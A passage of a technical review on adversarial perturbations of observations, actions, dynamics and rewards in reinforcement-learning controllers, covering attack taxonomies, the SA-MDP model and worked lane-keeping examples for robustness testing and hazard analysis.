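# Adversarial perturbation of observations and actions in learned controllers: classification by Markov decision process component, hazard analysis and robustness testing

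## Learned controllers, decision processes and perturbations

A learned controller is a rule, now usually a neural network, that steers a physical or simulated system such as a drone, a robot arm or part of a power grid. Reinforcement learning produces the rule by trial and error. A training program runs the controller, scores the results and adjusts the rule to raise the score. In use, the controller takes in measurements and sends out commands, and both pass through sensors, wires, radio links and software that can change them. Such a change is called a perturbation, and it is adversarial if a person or a search program chose it to make the controller perform badly. A perturbation can cause an accident even when the controller's rule works exactly as trained.

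The mechanism, in which a false observation leads to a harmful action, predates learned controllers. On 25 February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 was descending towards Amsterdam Schiphol on autopilot. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) found that the left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, showed −8 feet, and that the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust, then cut thrust as it would just before touchdown. According to the Board's early statement, the reading had jumped directly from 1,950 feet to −8 feet. The aircraft slowed below its stalling speed and crashed, killing nine people.

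Cutting thrust would have been right for an aircraft about to touch down. The autothrottle mode that did so normally engages below 27 feet, according to FlightGlobal's *Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 stalled as faulty altimeter triggered thrust cut*. Dekker (2023), in a human-factors report on the crash, notes that the cockpit gave the crew no failure flag, warning or light for the altimeter, and that the autopilot kept tracking the glideslope while the autothrottle held thrust back. Engineers had written this thrust logic by hand. A trained network would have been at least as vulnerable to the faulty reading, since nobody can tell from its weights how it will respond to an input absent from its training data.

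### The control loop as a decision process

A learned controller operates in a loop. A sensor measures the controlled system and delivers an observation. The controller's rule, called the policy, turns the observation into an action. An actuator, such as a motor, valve or throttle servo, turns the action into force or flow. This changes the condition of the controlled system, which the sensor then measures again. Leveson and Thomas (2018) draw much the same loop in their guide to hazard analysis, *STPA Handbook*, and point out that problems can arise anywhere in it.

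The usual mathematical description is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) gives it as a tuple of five items, here with the letter T for the transition function:

- S, the set of states, where a state s is the true condition of the controlled system;
- A, the set of actions;
- T(s′ | s, a), the probability that the system moves to state s′ after action a in state s (these probabilities are the dynamics);
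- R(s, a, s′), the reward, a number that scores the step;
- γ, the discount factor, between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, though many policies give only one action per state. The return of a run is its accumulated discounted reward, Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% as much as the same reward now. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

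Control theory usually minimizes cost, where reinforcement learning maximizes reward. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) relates the two by equating the cost of a step with the negative of its discounted reward. Work on safe reinforcement learning also uses "cost" more narrowly, for a separate tally of safety violations, which is the sense used here. Return measures how well the task went, while cost measures how often, or how badly, the system broke a safety limit, so a run can do well on one and very badly on the other.

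An MDP hands the policy the true state, which is precisely what the Boeing's autothrottle did not have. The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) repairs this. It adds a set of possible observations and an observation function O(o | s), the probability of observing o when the state is s. The plain MDP is then the special case in which o always equals s. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey of attacks on learned controllers, take the POMDP as their general model, and its parts match the links of the loop:

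| Link in the loop | Place in the formal model | On the Schiphol approach |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Observation function O | Left radio altimeter |
| Policy | π, which stands outside the tuple | Autothrottle logic |
| Actuator | Carries the action a into T | Thrust command to both engines |
| Controlled system | State s and transition function T | Aircraft, with its true height and speed |

The tuple does not match the control loop exactly. It has no separate entry for the actuator, so whatever happens to a command after the policy issues it is formally part of the dynamics. Reward has no row because a deployed loop does not use it, and Schott and colleagues note that the reward function is used only during training.

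A policy that accepts an instantaneous fall of almost 2,000 feet is arguably unsound. In a POMDP, a single observation may not determine the state, so in principle the policy should use the whole history of observations. Schott and colleagues write their policies as functions of the latest observation alone, for ease of notation, but a policy that really receives only that observation cannot detect a jump. They also cite evidence that recurrent networks, which carry information from step to step, are less affected by a perturbation of a single frame. The judgement that the policy is not at fault is therefore relative to the information its designers gave it.

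### Where perturbations come from

Noise, faults, changed conditions and attackers can all put a false value into the control loop or change how the system responds, but they behave differently enough to need separate names.

Random noise is the scatter of a sensor reading or actuator output around its proper value, and it does not depend on how the policy will respond. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) try out their hazard-analysis method, *RL-STPA*, on a learned drone controller. Their test grid includes Gaussian noise on both sensors and actuators, with a standard deviation of up to 0.5.

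A component fault is a defect in a part. It tends to persist, and it can produce values that ordinary noise would practically never produce. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists inertial sensors that drift, motors that stall and communication links that lose packets. Lost packets leave the controller acting on stale feedback. Terms vary between sources, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an international standard that defines a failure as the inability of a system to perform a required function within specified limits. By that definition the altimeter failed, but whether the autothrottle failed depends on how its specification is written. An accident can also happen without a failed part. Leveson and Thomas recount that the leg sensors on the Mars Polar Lander gave false touchdown signals while the legs were deploying. Such sensors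 were expected to do this, but the software requirements did not include it, and the software shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of training and those of use, even though no component has failed. For example, the payload may be heavier than in the simulator, the floor may have less grip, or fog may appear in camera images when there was none in training. The shift may affect the sensor readings, how the system responds, or both.

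An adversarial perturbation differs from other perturbations because the attacker chooses it based on the policy. An attacker with access to the policy's neural network can calculate which small change to the input changes the output most, and apply it when it would do the most harm. Random noise of the same size would mostly change the input in harmless directions.

By convention, safety covers random faults and security covers deliberate acts. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of robot safety, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the two often have similar consequences. For example, an attacker's laser pulse and a chance reflection can cause the same perception failure. Knowing a perturbation's origin therefore helps little in predicting its effect on the controlled system, though it does help in estimating how often to expect the perturbation and whether it will be aimed at the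 policy's weak points.

### The adversary as a test instrument

Engineers use adversaries even where they expect no attacker, mostly because random testing is unlikely to find rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) considers a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting the failure, but a search that aims at failure can distinguish this system from one that never fails. If a capable search finds nothing, that is decent evidence that unforeseen randomness within the range searched won't cause a failure either. Self-driving cars are the standard example. Carlini and colleagues doubt that real adversaries have much financial motive to crash them, but *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) still recommends studying a car's worst case where nobody expects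 an attack. Control theorists have long reasoned this way. Robust control seeks one fixed controller that stays stable under every disturbance within a stated bound.

The search is harder for a controller than for an image classifier, because the adversary must find a sequence of disturbances and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) reviews the algorithms for this task. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation*, a shorter account of the same field, distinguishes three goals: finding any sequence that ends in failure (falsification), finding the most probable such sequence (most-likely-failure analysis), and calculating the overall probability of failure (estimation). Estimation requires a model of how often each disturbance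 occurs.

A worst-case test by falsification can show that a sequence leading to failure exists, but not how likely that sequence is to occur in operation. If the search finds no failure, the system may still be unsafe, because the search may have been poor. Stanford AI Lab lists as an open question how confident one can be in a system's safety after such a search.

### Hazards, threat models and budgets

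A perturbation or a bad action can lead to an accident but is not itself an accident. Leveson and Thomas define a loss as something unacceptable to the people with a stake in the system, such as death, damage or a failed mission. A hazard is a state of the system, or a set of conditions, that will lead to a loss when combined with some worst-case environment. For their delivery drone, Senczyszyn and colleagues list damage to the drone as a loss and flying closer than 0.25 metres to an obstacle as a hazard. By these definitions, the hazard at Schiphol was flying too slowly to stay up, and the reading of −8 feet was a cause of it.

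A perturbation that is only a nuisance on some flights can be fatal under other conditions. The Dutch Safety Board reports that Boeing and many airlines already knew of trouble with the radio altimeter system but did not regard it as a safety problem, because crews had always coped. On the fatal flight in 2009, the aircraft had to join its glide path from above. Low thrust is normal in that manoeuvre, which hid the fault from the pilots.

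A controller is robust only relative to a threat model, which specifies what the adversary can change, what it knows, what it aims to achieve and the limits on its perturbations. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume that the adversary knows the system completely. This assumption is false for accidental perturbations, such as those caused by weather, but it is conservative, because a controller that withstands every perturbation available to a fully informed adversary also withstands accidental ones within the same limits.

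The limit on how much the adversary may do is its budget. A common form caps the size of the change at each step, for instance |o − s| ≤ ε, where ε is the largest error allowed. More generally, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) attaches to each state s a set B(s) of neighbouring states that the adversary may show in its place, for example those within the sensor's measurement error. A budget can also cap the number of steps or sensors affected. Write Δ for the set of perturbation sequences δ that the budget allows. The worst-case return of a fixed policy π is then

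J_worst(π) = min over δ in Δ of E[Σ γᵗrₜ],

where E is the expected value over whatever randomness remains. Random testing estimates the average of the same quantity over some distribution of perturbations, which can be far higher.

The result of a worst-case test depends on Δ, the set of allowed perturbations. If Δ is too large, the worst case consists of situations that will never arise, and Schott and colleagues warn that training against an extremely large set pushes a policy towards choosing its actions at random. If Δ is too small, the test misses real accidents. A limit of ten feet on altimeter error would have excluded the Schiphol reading, which was wrong by almost 2,000 feet, but allowing one sensor to report any value would have included it. Carlini and colleagues concede that limits on perturbation size match real threats poorly, but defend them as a minimum test because a system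 that fails under small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too.

### A controller small enough to check by hand

Take a vehicle that has to stay in its lane. Its state x is a single number, the sideways distance from the middle of the lane, scaled so that the edges lie at −1 and 1. The dynamics are

xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + aₜ.

Left alone, the deviation grows by a fifth at every step. A vehicle that starts at 0.8 moves to 0.96 and then to 1.152, which is off the road. The loss is |x| > 1. The policy steers back in proportion to what it observes:

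aₜ = −0.7oₜ.

A trained network would put a more complicated function in place of −0.7o, but the loop would be the same. When the sensor is accurate, o = x, and when the actuator is faithful, the command reaches the vehicle unchanged. Substitution then gives

xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ − 0.7xₜ = 0.5xₜ.

Each step halves the deviation. The vehicle starts at 0.8, moves to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, and is at 0.8 × 0.5ᵗ after t steps.

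To complete the decision process, let the reward at each step be −x² and the discount factor 0.9. The return from 0.8 is then −0.64 × (1 + 0.225 + 0.225² + …), or about −0.83. The cost, which counts the steps with |x| > 1, is zero. Steering with −1.2 times the observation would give a higher return, −0.64, by bringing the vehicle to the middle in one step. The gentler rule is still safe, since it keeps the vehicle in the lane from any starting point in the lane.

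Which states are hazards depends on the budget. With a budget of zero, no state between −1 and 1 is a hazard, because the next state always lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

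## Classifying perturbations by the part of the decision process they change

An adversary must choose which part of the control loop to perturb. With the lane-keeping vehicle, it could falsify the reading, change the steering command after the policy has issued it, or make the vehicle drift outwards faster. Most classifications of perturbations start from this choice, and researchers have taken their classes from the Markov decision process because it already names most parts of the loop. Even so, six schemes published between 2019 and 2025 differ in how many main classes they have, from two to four, and in whether they include reward. Some also use "state" for what the policy observes.

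### Six schemes

*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) divides attacks by whether the attacker changes the policy's observations, its actions or the dynamics of the environment. Malware in camera software, for example, could change pixel values before the image reaches the policy. A flaw in a Bluetooth link could let an attacker rewrite commands on their way to an actuator. An attacker might change the dynamics by altering the surface of a road, or by shifting a robot's mass so that it loses its balance under a policy that used to work.

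Xiao and colleagues set out partly to find kinds of attack that nobody had tried. Of the 12 attacks in their summary, which include their own, ten are on observations, one is on actions and one is on dynamics. This imbalance probably has more to do with how easy the attacks are to implement than with how dangerous they are. Schott and colleagues point out that perturbing an observation or an action only requires modifying a vector passed between functions, while perturbing the state or the transition function requires modifying the environment itself. The attack on dynamics is also the only one of the 12 that Xiao and colleagues mark as physically applicable. The number of published attacks in a class is therefore a poor guide to how often that class will occur outside a simulator.

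In *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020) classify attacks by whether they target the state, action, reward or model. They describe their survey as the first attempt to classify attacks by the components of the learning pipeline, though Xiao and colleagues had done much the same a year earlier. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same four classes for work published from 2021 onwards.

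Unlike the other categories, "model" does not correspond to an entry in the MDP tuple. Wu and colleagues define an attack on the model as a change to its structure, parameters or weights, but the three papers they describe under that heading each copy a policy by querying it or watching it act. Copying changes nothing in the control loop, although an attacker can then use the copy to prepare false observations. Changing the weights would give the system a different policy, which is a serious threat but a separate problem from changes to the inputs or outputs of a sound policy.

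*Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a review, classifies training methods by what the simulated adversary controls during training. In a transition-robust design, the adversary picks the transition function from a set of possible ones. In a disturbance-robust design, it applies external forces to the controlled system. In an action-robust design, it corrupts the policy's output, and in an observation-robust design, it distorts what the policy perceives. The distinction between transition and disturbance depends more on how the system is modelled than on its physics. For example, a loss of friction can be simulated as a changed transition function or as a force at the points of contact, and both would be classified as changes to the dynamics in an attack taxonomy.

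Schott and colleagues reduce the number of classes by separating two verbs. To perturb is to modify an element of a single step, and to alter is to change a component of the decision process. An adversary can perturb five elements: the observation, the action, the current state, the transition function and the next state. Only two components change as a result. Perturbing the observation alters the observation function O, and perturbing any of the other four elements alters the transition function T. Suppose, for instance, that an adversary replaces the action a by a′ with probability Ψ(a′ | a). The altered transition function is then

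T̃(s′ | s, a) = Σ Ψ(a′ | a) T(s′ | s, a′),

where the sum runs over all actions a′. From the policy's side the system simply responds strangely to commands, and nothing in T̃ shows whether the trouble lies in the steering motor or in the road. This is a tidy way to deal with a tuple that has no entry for the actuator. Whether it is preferable to a separate class for actions depends on the use. An engineer deciding which component to protect needs the separate class, while a mathematician can prove one result about T and apply it to both.

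Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) return to three classes (observation, action and environment) in *Robust Gymnasium* and combine them in one formal model, the Disrupted-MDP.

| Scheme | What it sorts | Main classes | Where a changed reward goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Attacks | Observations; actions; environment dynamics | Nowhere |
| Ilahi and colleagues | Attacks | State, including observations; action; reward; model | A class of its own |
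| *Robust Reinforcement Learning* | Training methods | Transition; disturbance; action; observation | With transitions |
| Schott and colleagues | Attacks, and training against them | Observation function; transition function | Left out as a matter of training |
| Gu and colleagues | Disturbances for tests | Observation; action; environment | Split between observation and environment |
| Wu and colleagues | Attacks | State, including observations and environment; reward; action; model | A class of its own |

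### The Disrupted-MDP step by step

Gu and colleagues built the Disrupted-MDP as the basis for Robust-Gymnasium, a set of more than sixty simulated tasks for testing robustness. With H for the number of steps in a run, it is the tuple

(S, A, H, T, R, D_s, D_r, D_a).

The three new entries are functions that distort the state, the reward and the action. T and R are the transition and reward functions actually in force, which may differ from the nominal T⁰ and R⁰ that the designers expected. Whatever turns the nominal pair into the actual pair is the environment disruptor. One step of the loop then runs as follows:

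1. The environment puts out the true state sₜ and the reward rₜ.
2. The observation disruptor turns them into s̃ₜ = D_s(sₜ) and r̃ₜ = D_r(rₜ), which go to the agent.
3. The policy draws an action aₜ from π(· | s̃ₜ).
4. The action disruptor turns the action into ãₜ = D_a(aₜ).
5. The environment moves to a new state drawn from T(· | sₜ, ãₜ) and issues the next reward, R(sₜ, ãₜ).

The last step uses the true state sₜ, not the observed s̃ₜ, so a false observation can do harm only by changing the agent's action. Schott and colleagues likewise note that an observation perturbation at one step affects the rest of the run only if it changes the policy's decision, while a change in the dynamics at even one step affects everything afterwards. The score also uses true quantities, since the agent's objective is the expected sum of R(sₜ, ãₜ), regardless of the rewards it was shown.

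Suppose the lane vehicle, which steers by −0.7 times its reading, is at 0.8 and each disruptor in turn changes one number by 0.3:

| Disruptor | Change | Steering that reaches the vehicle | Next deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | −0.56 | 0.40 |
| Observation | Sensor reads 0.5 instead of 0.8 | −0.35 | 0.61 |
| Action | Actuator adds 0.3 to the command | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Environment | Growth factor is 1.5 instead of 1.2 | −0.56 | 0.64 |

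The policy multiplies the sensor error by 0.7, so a sensor error does less damage here than an equal actuator error. But the three budgets are not comparable, despite their equal sizes, because one is a distance, another an amount of steering and the third a rate of growth. The formalism also allows all the disruptors to act at once. Each change alone leaves the vehicle in its lane, but the three together put it at 1.15, off the road, in a single step.

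All of the disruptors can act randomly or adversarially. Gu and colleagues add two modes for the environment alone: a shift in the robot's body, such as a torso length of 0.5 instead of 0.3, and a disturbance in its surroundings, such as wind or changed friction. A disruptor may act at every step, once per episode or at varying intervals.

The formalism does not fully cover time delays. Gu and colleagues list them among the reasons an observation may be wrong, but D_s takes only the current state as its input. It therefore cannot represent a stale reading after a lost data packet unless the modeller enlarges the state to include past readings.

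### Three meanings of "state"

In a plain MDP the policy receives the state itself, so a false reading can only be classed as a change to the state. This may explain why Ilahi and colleagues file attacks on camera images under the state space, and write that an adversary who targets the state space can perturb the sensors. The explanation fits Wu and colleagues less well, since they describe the partially observable version, which has a separate observation function. Their introduction names five targets, which are the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies, but their scheme then groups observations and environment under "state space". They list changed transition rules, changed reward functions and noise that disrupts observations as ways to manipulate the environment, so altered pixels and altered dynamics fall into the same class.

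Schott and colleagues define a state perturbation as a change to the state of the system itself. They distinguish two types by timing. A next-state perturbation occurs before the policy's next decision, so the policy can observe it. A current-state perturbation occurs after the policy has decided but before its action takes effect.

"Adding 0.2 to the state" can therefore mean three things for the vehicle at 0.8, where an undisturbed step leads to 0.4:

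- The sensor reads 1.0 while the vehicle stays at 0.8. The policy steers harder than it needs to, and the vehicle moves to 0.26.
- A gust pushes the vehicle to 1.0 before the policy takes its reading. The policy responds to the true position, and the vehicle moves to 0.5.
- The same gust arrives just after the reading. The policy steers for 0.8, and the vehicle moves to 0.64.

The vehicle ends up closer to the middle with the false reading than with no perturbation, and further out with either gust. A second position sensor could expose the false reading but would do nothing about a gust. Anyone comparing published results on "state perturbations" has to check which kind the experimenters applied.

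### Does reward belong in the scheme?

Schott and colleagues leave out reward perturbations because they consider them relevant only to training. Ilahi and colleagues and Wu and colleagues each give them a separate class. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* discusses uncertain rewards together with uncertain transitions. The Disrupted-MDP assigns false reports of the reward to the observation disruptor and changes in the reward function itself to the environment disruptor.

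Once a policy has stopped learning, every choice of D_r produces the same distribution of states and actions, the same true return and the same cost. This follows from the five steps of the Disrupted-MDP. The reported reward r̃ₜ appears in step 2 and in no later step, the action depends on s̃ₜ, and the next state depends on sₜ and ãₜ. Gu and colleagues' formula for the policy contains only the observed state, although they write at one point that the agent acts on both the observed state and the observed reward. Where they introduce the observed reward, they say that the agent uses it to update its policy.

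A false reward can do great damage in this way. Suppose a training program compares three rules for the lane vehicle starting at 0.8: steer with −1.2 times the reading, steer with −0.7 times the reading, or never steer. The true returns are −0.64, about −0.83 and minus infinity. The last return is infinite because, without steering, each discounted penalty is 0.9 × 1.2² = 1.296 times the one before. If D_r reverses the sign of every reward, the reported returns become 0.64, about 0.83 and plus infinity, and the program selects the rule that never steers. In use, this policy lets the vehicle drift off the road in two steps, even if every sensor and actuator works perfectly.

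The literature that Wu and colleagues collect fits this analysis. They summarise 24 papers and mark five as concerned with reward alone, none of which is a clear case of false rewards harming a finished policy. Four of the five are marked only for training-time attacks, though one of these, ReLara, supplies extra rewards to speed up learning and is not an attack. The fifth is also marked for test time, but they describe it as an attack that rewrites the rewards in a stored dataset before an agent learns from it.

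Leaving reward out is therefore right for a fixed policy, but not for every controller. If a controller keeps learning in use, a false reward at one step changes its policy at later steps, so the reward channel is open to attack for as long as learning continues. Designers can also feed the latest reward to the policy as an input. The reward is then an observation, and an error in it belongs with the sensor errors.

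### Knowledge, goal, timing and stage

Attack taxonomies classify perturbations by the part of the decision process they change and by attributes of the attacker. Two of these attributes, knowledge and goal, do not apply to random faults, which is a good reason for safety work to classify perturbations first by the part they change.

A white-box attacker knows the policy network's architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker lacks the weights. Xiao and colleagues further divide black-box attacks by whether the attacker knows the architecture and whether the attacker can query the network. Ilahi and colleagues add a grey-box class for attackers with limited knowledge. How well secrecy protects a policy depends partly on the size of its input. An attacker who can only make queries can estimate the effect of each input number by querying the network with values slightly above and below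 the current one. For the lane vehicle, readings of 0.81 and 0.79 produce commands of −0.567 and −0.553, which give a slope of −0.7 that fully describes the policy. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels would take 20,000 queries per frame. Xiao and colleagues list this method as too slow for real time, and propose sampling only some of the pixels to reduce the number of queries.

Schott and colleagues also distinguish attacks by goal. Some maximise the immediate change in the policy's action, and others minimise the return of the whole run. Either kind can also have a specific target, such as a chosen action or a crash. When the vehicle is at 0.8, a reading that is wrong by 0.3 in either direction changes the steering by 0.21, so the two errors count equally for an attack aimed at changing the action. But the low reading leaves the vehicle at 0.61, while the high one brings it to 0.19, nearer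 the middle than a correct reading would. A test that reports only how far the actions moved can therefore count a helpful error as a successful attack. Attacks on the long-term return avoid this mistake, although Schott and colleagues note that they usually take much more effort to prepare.

Ilahi and colleagues also separate active attacks, which change the agent's behaviour, from passive ones, which only gather information about it. Passive attacks are not perturbations, and the policy-copying papers that Wu and colleagues classify under "model" would fit better in the passive category.

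Timing covers how often the adversary acts and at which steps. Xiao and colleagues also ask whether the attacker can compute each perturbation fast enough, and whether it uses earlier frames or only the current one. Whether an error causes a failure can depend on when it occurs. If the lane vehicle starts at 0.8, a single false reading sends it off the road only if the error exceeds about 0.86 at the first step, 1.14 at the second or 1.29 at the third. The threshold rises because the vehicle moves towards the middle in the meantime.

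The stage at which a perturbation occurs, training or deployment, is separate from the component it changes, though the two are easy to confuse. Wu and colleagues describe attacks that change the transition rules during training so that the learner ends up with a policy the attacker chose. If the same change is made after training, a fixed policy stays the same but its actions have different effects. Both cases change the dynamics, but a test on the finished controller can reproduce only the second.

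### A classification by risk

A safety engineer may prefer to start with what can go wrong and then ask which signal caused it. Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) took this approach in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*. They selected 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning and risk published between January 2017 and August 2022, identified 178 risk factors in them, and sorted these factors into 13 types. The two largest types are hazard states (36 factors), which the agent should avoid but can survive, and death states (32), in which it fails at its task.

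The three types whose names suggest perturbations, "random transition" (22 factors), "adversary" (5) and "state obfuscation" (2), do not match any class in the attack taxonomies. A random transition occurs when the system does something other than what the agent intended. The cause may be a slippery floor or imprecise controls, which the Disrupted-MDP would assign to different disruptors. An adversary is another acting entity with an opposed goal, as in a game, and it acts in the environment without necessarily altering the agent's signals. State obfuscation means that the agent works in a partially observable process and has to infer its current state. This includes cases where no one has falsified the observations, such as a camera that cannot see round a corner.

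Villalobos-Arias and colleagues' formal definitions are poorly suited to representing false observations. They define a risk factor as a set of transitions, each made up of a state, an action and a next state, and their MDP has no observation function. A corrupted reading changes only which action the agent takes, not which transitions are possible.

The low counts for adversaries and obfuscation reflect what authors in one field chose to model, and the search terms would have missed most papers on adversarial attacks, so the counts are no reason to worry less about sensors or attackers. None of the 72 papers in the mapping used a worst-case criterion, even though most of the methods in *Robust Reinforcement Learning* are based on worst-case optimisation. Two neighbouring fields seem to have worked on similar failures with little contact.

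Villalobos-Arias and colleagues' checklist for designers is closer to the attack taxonomies. One of its 11 questions is whether the agent sees reality correctly or has imprecise sensors, and another is whether it can execute its actions as intended or has imprecise actuators. These correspond to the observation and action disruptors, though the wording suggests noise more than an attack. No question directly addresses whether the environment will respond in use as it did in training, so a designer who relied only on the list could overlook a change in the dynamics.

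Unlike the attack taxonomies, the risk mapping rates each factor by seven attributes, including how severe the worst outcome is, how often it occurs and whether the agent can still reach its goal afterwards. The most common ratings for random transitions are no real-world severity and a reversible effect. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues add that such transitions pose no danger by themselves but can interact with other risk factors. For example, if a death state is within reach, an agent that knows exactly where it is may still enter it by chance.

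## Perturbed observations

Researchers have studied false observations more than any other class of perturbation. In 2020, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* introduced a formal model for this class, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). The model exactly defines the worst attack on a policy and explains why a best defence may not exist.

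### The state-adversarial decision process

An SA-MDP is an ordinary MDP with one extra component, the set B(s) of states that the adversary may show in place of s. It works like the Disrupted-MDP with only the observation disruptor active. The adversary uses a rule ν to pick a false state s̃ = ν(s) from B(s), and the policy selects an action a with probability π(a | s̃). The system then moves from the true state s to state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), and the reward is R(s, a, s′).

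The adversary chooses based only on the current state and follows the same rule for the whole run. This suits attacks on a network whose weights no longer change.

In a POMDP, the modeller fixes the observation function in advance, whereas an adversary picks the perturbation ν after studying the policy. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, treat this as a Stackelberg game, in which the controller first commits to a policy and the attacker then responds with the best attack on it. Only the attacker sees the true states.

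For a given policy and a given adversary, the expected return from state s satisfies

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | ν(s)) Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The false state appears only inside π. For the worst adversary the equation becomes

V_worst(s) = min over s̃ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | s̃) Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV_worst(s′)].

One can solve this equation by substituting any guess for V_worst into the right-hand side, then repeating with the result. Each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so the guesses converge on a single answer. This is practical for small systems with a finite number of states. For a policy that works from camera images, attackers have to approximate the solution.

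### The best attack on a fixed policy

If the controller's policy π is fixed, it is part of the adversary's environment, so the adversary's problem is also an MDP. This MDP has the same states as the controller's, and its reward is the controller's reward with the sign reversed. Its actions are the false states that the adversary may show, and showing s̃ in state s leads to s′ with probability Σₐ π(a | s̃) T(s′ | s, a). By standard MDP results, under the usual conditions, some optimal attack is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can search for such an attack.

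In the lane-keeping example, suppose that the position sensor can be wrong by at most e, so that B(x) is the interval from x − e to x + e. If the reading is o = x + d, with |d| ≤ e, the loop becomes

xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ − 0.7(xₜ + dₜ) = 0.5xₜ − 0.7dₜ.

The worst error has the full size e and makes the vehicle seem nearer the middle than it is, so that the policy steers too little. The distance from the middle then follows

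|xₜ₊₁| = 0.5|xₜ| + 0.7e,

and it approaches 1.4e, the value that reproduces itself in this equation. With e = 0.6 the limit is 0.84. A vehicle that starts at 0.8 moves to 0.82, 0.83 and 0.835, and no attack within the budget can push it off the road from any starting point in the lane. The cost stays at zero. The return, however, falls from about −0.83 to about −6.9, because the vehicle spends the whole run near the edge. A test that reported only the return would make this attack look disastrous.

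The limit 1.4e is beyond the edge of the lane when e exceeds about 0.71. With e = 0.8, a vehicle that starts at 0.8 moves to 0.96 and then to 1.04, which is outside the lane and therefore a loss.

### Why there may be no best defence

Finding the best policy against the best attack is much harder than finding the best attack. The 2020 paper demonstrates this with a ring of three states and two actions, "stay" and "move on". Moving on from state 1 earns a reward of 1, as does staying in state 2 or 3, and everything else earns nothing. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary may show the agent any state in place of the true one.

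| Policy | Return from states 1, 2 and 3 without an attack | Return under the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| Move on from 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Toss a coin in every state | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 |

The policy in the first row is the best one for the ordinary MDP. The adversary makes its every action wrong by showing state 2 when the system is in state 1, and state 1 when it is in state 2 or 3. The other three policies ignore what they observe, so the adversary cannot change their actions.

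In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy always does at least as well as any random one. Here, none of the eight deterministic policies matches the coin toss from all three states. Six act differently in different states and earn nothing under attack. The other two, in the last two rows, each earn less than 50 from at least one state.

No policy is best from every state, either. A policy earns 100 from states 2 and 3 only if it always stays there, whatever the observation. Since the adversary can show state 1 in both places, the policy must also stay when it observes state 1. It then earns nothing from state 1, where the coin toss earns 50. In an ordinary MDP, the designer can choose the action for each state separately, but under attack the choice made for one observation applies in every true state where the adversary can show it.

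This result concerns only whether one policy can be best from every starting state at once. A designer who knows how often each start occurs can still rank policies by their average return. If all three starts are equally likely, always staying averages about 67, against 50 for the coin toss. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, cite a proof that a policy with the best expected return can be found when these frequencies are known.

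The result also covers only policies that use just the current observation. Sun and Zheng give the policy a memory, which is a set of possible true states. After each action, the set grows to include every state reachable from it, and the next observation rules some out. With this memory, the policy would have rejected the Schiphol reading. The memory does not help the lane vehicle against a steady error. If every reading is e too near the middle, the possible positions span 2e, the dynamics stretch this to 2.4e, and the next reading cuts it back to 2e.

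For large errors, the lane vehicle has no safe policy. A first reading of 0 is compatible with both x = e and x = −e, so the policy must give the same command in both cases. The two positions are 2.4e apart after one step, so they cannot both be inside a lane of width 2 if e is greater than about 0.83. No training method can remove this limit, but adding a second sensor could.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* also gives a bound on the damage. The best attack lowers the return from any state by at most α times the largest difference between the policy's action probabilities at a true state and at a permitted false one. The difference is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap, and

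α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × max |R|.

With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, α is 19,802. No policy in the three-state example can lose more than 100, so the bound is informative there only for distances below about 0.005. The bound has mainly been used to argue for training policies whose actions barely change when the observation does.

That argument can mislead. For the lane vehicle, compare three rules that steer by −0.4, −0.7 and −1.2 times the reading:

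| Rule | Largest change in steering when e = 0.6 | Limit of the deviation | Largest e without a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4o | 0.24 | 2e, or 1.2 | 0.50 |
| −0.7o | 0.42 | 1.4e, or 0.84 | 0.71 |
| −1.2o | 0.72 | 1.2e, or 0.72 | 0.83 |

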